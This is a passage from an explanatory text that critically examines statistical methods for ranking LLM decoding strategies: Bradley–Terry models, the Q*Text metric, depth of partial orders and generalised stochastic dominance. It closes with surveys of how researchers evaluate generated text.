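| All three | α = 0.4, k = 10 (0.0384) | α = 0.4, k = 5 (0.0377) |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, which lists the worths, but the main text names different winners. Over all the prompts, the model gives the winner a 50.5 per cent chance of beating the runner-up when they do not tie, so the two are almost evenly matched.

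Other differences in worth are implausibly large. Neighbouring values of k should give similar text, but for Mistral with α = 0.4 the overall worth is 0.038 at k = 10, 0.004 at k = 20 and about 0.02 at k = 50. Yet on Wikipedia and news prompts taken separately, k = 20 has a slightly higher worth than k = 10. The combination that ranks first on news has an overall worth of only 0.0025, less than a fifteenth of the overall winner's.

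Faulty input may be part of the explanation. The model uses the same dominance results as the earlier counts of clear winners, in which settings with k = 1 should have tied but did not. Top-k sampling and contrastive search are both greedy search when k = 1, so they should have the same worth, but for Mistral top-k sampling has a worth of 0.0009 and contrastive search with α = 0.4 has 0.0126.

The model also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but the roughly 329 million comparisons come from 1.86 million texts, each compared 353 times. One unusually bad text can therefore produce hundreds of losses, which makes the results look better supported than they are.

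### How far the two rankings disagree

Garces Arias and colleagues also counted how often each combination had the highest Q\*Text across the 5,261 prompts. The table compares these counts with the Bradley–Terry worths. All the combinations in the table use contrastive search.

| Combination | Prompts with the highest Q\*Text | Bradley–Terry worth |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 2, α = 0.8, k = 1 | 1,083 | 0.0003 |
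| Mistral, α = 0.8, k = 1 | 656 | 0.0018 |
| Falcon 2, α = 0.8, k = 5 | 335 | 0.0005 |
| Mistral, α = 0.4, k = 5 | 11 | 0.0377 |
| Mistral, α = 0.4, k = 10 | 0 | 0.0384 |

The combination with the highest Bradley–Terry worth never has the highest Q\*Text on any prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the combination that most often has the highest Q\*Text would beat it in less than 1 per cent of comparisons that are not ties. These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a combination can have a good average Q\*Text without coming first on any prompt.

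The Q\*Text counts also contradict the claim by Garces Arias and colleagues that Q\*Text favours moderate settings of contrastive search, with α at 0.4 or 0.6 and k at 5, 10 or 15. In their tables, these settings came first on only 6 per cent of prompts, while settings with k = 1 came first on 72 per cent. Setting k = 1 means greedy search, whose texts had an average diversity of about 0.10. Under the published formula, a text with that diversity can score at most about 12, so the k = 1 wins are hard to believe and probably come from the same fault as the broken ties. Without these wins, Falcon 2 with α = 0.8 and k = 5 leads on Q\*Text, but its worth is still very low.

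Some of the disagreement comes from how the rankings treat beam search. Beam-search text has the best coherence and perplexity, so other methods rarely dominate it, even when it is repetitive. Five of the twelve combinations with the highest worths use beam search. Q\*Text, which gives most of its weight to diversity, ranks beam search near the bottom. Human raters partly agreed with each ranking. They liked contrastive search at the moderate settings that have high worths, but on one prompt they put beam search with a width of 50 among the worst five, although Mistral with that setting has the eighth-highest worth.

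Garces Arias and colleagues recommend Q\*Text to researchers who need to know how much better one method is than another, and the Bradley–Terry model to those who need only a complete ranking. But the two approaches give different best configurations, and neither result is reliable until someone recalculates the underlying scores.

### The most typical partial order

Both approaches put all the methods in a single ranking. Union-free generic depth, the paper's third approach, allows pairs of methods to remain unranked. On each prompt, the dominance rule gives a partial order, meaning a list of which methods dominate which others, with some pairs left undecided. The depth of a partial order measures how central it is among the orders observed on all the prompts.

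The calculation draws sets of observed orders at random and checks whether the order in question lies between them. It lies between them if it contains every relation that all the orders in the set share, and no relation that is absent from all of them. The depth is then

depth = total weight of the sets that the order lies between / total weight of all the sets.

A set weighs more if its orders occurred on more prompts, and the calculation excludes sets that add nothing to smaller ones.

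For example, suppose that A dominates B on one prompt, B dominates C on a second and C dominates A on a third, with no other dominance. The sets are the three pairs of observed orders. The order "A dominates B" lies between the orders in each of the two pairs that include it, so its depth is 2/3. The order in which no method dominates any other lies between the orders in all three pairs, since the orders in a pair share no relation. Its depth is 1, although it did not occur on any prompt.

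Garces Arias and colleagues applied this to the four combinations with the highest Bradley–Terry worths on the 1,314 Wikipedia prompts. All four used Mistral with contrastive search. The order with the greatest depth, 0.977, was the one in which none of the four dominates another. They conclude that the four are incomparable.

That conclusion needs care, because the deepest order, the empty one, occurred on only one prompt. The most common order occurred on 646 prompts but had the lowest depth. Garces Arias and colleagues explain that few sets support the common order unless they include it, while almost every set supports the empty one. The result therefore means that no dominance relation holds consistently across prompts, not that the metrics usually disagree about these four methods. On all but one prompt, at least one method dominated another.

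Depth also takes a lot of computation. In the worst case, the number of sets doubles with every additional observation, so Garces Arias and colleagues limited the analysis to four combinations and one collection of prompts.

### The front based on generalised stochastic dominance

On a five-point human rating scale, 4 is better than 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not be worth as much as the step from 2 to 3. Averaging the ratings treats these steps as equal. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, by Garces Arias and colleagues, avoids this assumption by using a rule called generalised stochastic dominance.

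Suppose raters give method A's two texts a 2 ("Fair") and a 4 ("Very Good"), and both of method B's texts a 3 ("Good"). Both methods average 3. B is better if moving from "Fair" to "Good" matters more than moving from "Good" to "Very Good", and A is better if it matters less. We can't tell which is true from the ratings alone, so neither method dominates the other. Method C, with a 3 and a 4, dominates both, because its texts are worth at least as much as theirs however one values the steps.

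The general rule applies the same idea to several metrics at once. A value function u assigns a number to every possible combination of scores, and it counts as admissible if it meets two conditions:

1. A text that is at least as good as another on every metric never gets a lower value.
2. On metrics where differences are meaningful, a larger gain is worth at least as much as a smaller one, provided that the ratings improve over at least as wide a range. For example, going from a rating of 2 and a Q\*Text of 50 to a rating of 4 and a Q\*Text of 80 must be worth at least as much as going from 60 to 70 with the rating fixed at 3.

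Method S dominates method T if

average of u over S's texts ≥ average of u over T's texts, for every admissible u.

The front contains every method that no other method strictly dominates. It can be smaller than the ordinary Pareto front because it uses the size of differences where that size is meaningful, and because a method can dominate another without winning on every prompt. But all three methods in the circle at the start would still be on the front.

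A front calculated from a sample could result from the particular prompts sampled, so Garces Arias and colleagues add a statistical test. For each pair of methods, they calculate the smallest difference between the two averages over all admissible u. With u running from 0 to 1, this is −0.5 for A against B in the example, because some values of u make A much worse. For C against A it is 0, because no values put C behind. The test checks whether a method's result is too high to be plausible if the other method really dominated it. A method belongs on the front only if it passes against every other method.

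They used the test to check whether human text belongs on the front alongside five decoding methods. As in the study of 250 rated texts described earlier, Qwen 2.5 7B continued 50 prompts with each of the five methods. The original human continuation was the sixth text for each prompt. The three metrics were Q\*Text and the separate ratings of two of the researchers, who did not know which source had produced each text.

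Human text passed all five comparisons at the 5 per cent level, so none of the decoding methods appears to dominate it. This means only that no method appears to be at least as good as human text under every admissible way of valuing the scores. It does not show that human text is better than any of the five. Garces Arias and colleagues did not test the decoding methods against each other in this way, so the result does not rank them.

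They also calculated how many of the 50 prompts could come from a different distribution without the result losing significance. Four of the five comparisons remain significant with at most one such prompt, and the fifth with up to three. All five must be significant, so the whole result allows for only one. That is a small margin, because the prompts came from two different collections and the raters' standards may have shifted as they worked.

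The method still relies partly on arbitrary weights, because one of its three metrics, Q\*Text, is itself a weighted sum. Garces Arias and colleagues nevertheless present avoiding such weights as one of the method's advantages. If they tuned Q\*Text on the same ratings, as seems likely, its agreement with the two raters is partly a result of that tuning. Entering coherence and diversity as separate metrics would remove the weights, but it would probably leave more decoding methods on the front.

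### How researchers evaluate text in practice

Few studies combine metrics. The same paper by Garces Arias and colleagues includes a survey of text-generation preprints posted to arXiv between 2022 and 2024.

| Share of papers that | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| evaluate several metrics one by one | 83.9% | 88.0% |
| combine several criteria in one analysis | 10.2% | 7.6% |
| use both automatic and human evaluation | 39.5% | 45.2% |
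| use statistical inference, such as significance tests | 32.6% | 28.0% |
| report results without statistical validation | 57.3% | 61.5% |

When a paper reports several metrics separately, readers must combine them themselves, and the authors can emphasise the metrics on which their method does well. Without a significance test, readers also cannot tell which differences are larger than expected by chance.

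Combining metrics sensibly requires knowing what each one measures, and papers seldom explain this. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 text-generation papers published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About a quarter of the papers concern translation, so the survey covers more than open-ended text. In 50 papers that they read by hand, only 21 to 36 per cent of metric mentions included the quality the metric was meant to measure, and only 6 per cent of the papers gave this for every metric they used.

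The larger survey, by Yang and colleagues, also found that researchers working on dialogue and summarisation used the same popular metrics, such as BLEU, to measure coherence, fluency and relevance. If researchers use a metric to measure quality in general, they have no basis for choosing its weight.

A language model used as a judge can read a text and return a single overall score. In 2025, 46 per cent of the papers in the survey used such a judge and 43 per cent used human evaluation, but only 16 per cent checked the judge against people. In 70 papers that Yang and colleagues examined by hand, judges agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlation on fluency and coherence was about 0.4 or lower. A judge's overall score also depends on weights that nobody has written down, so a reader cannot check how much a repeated phrase counted compared with a lost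 plot.
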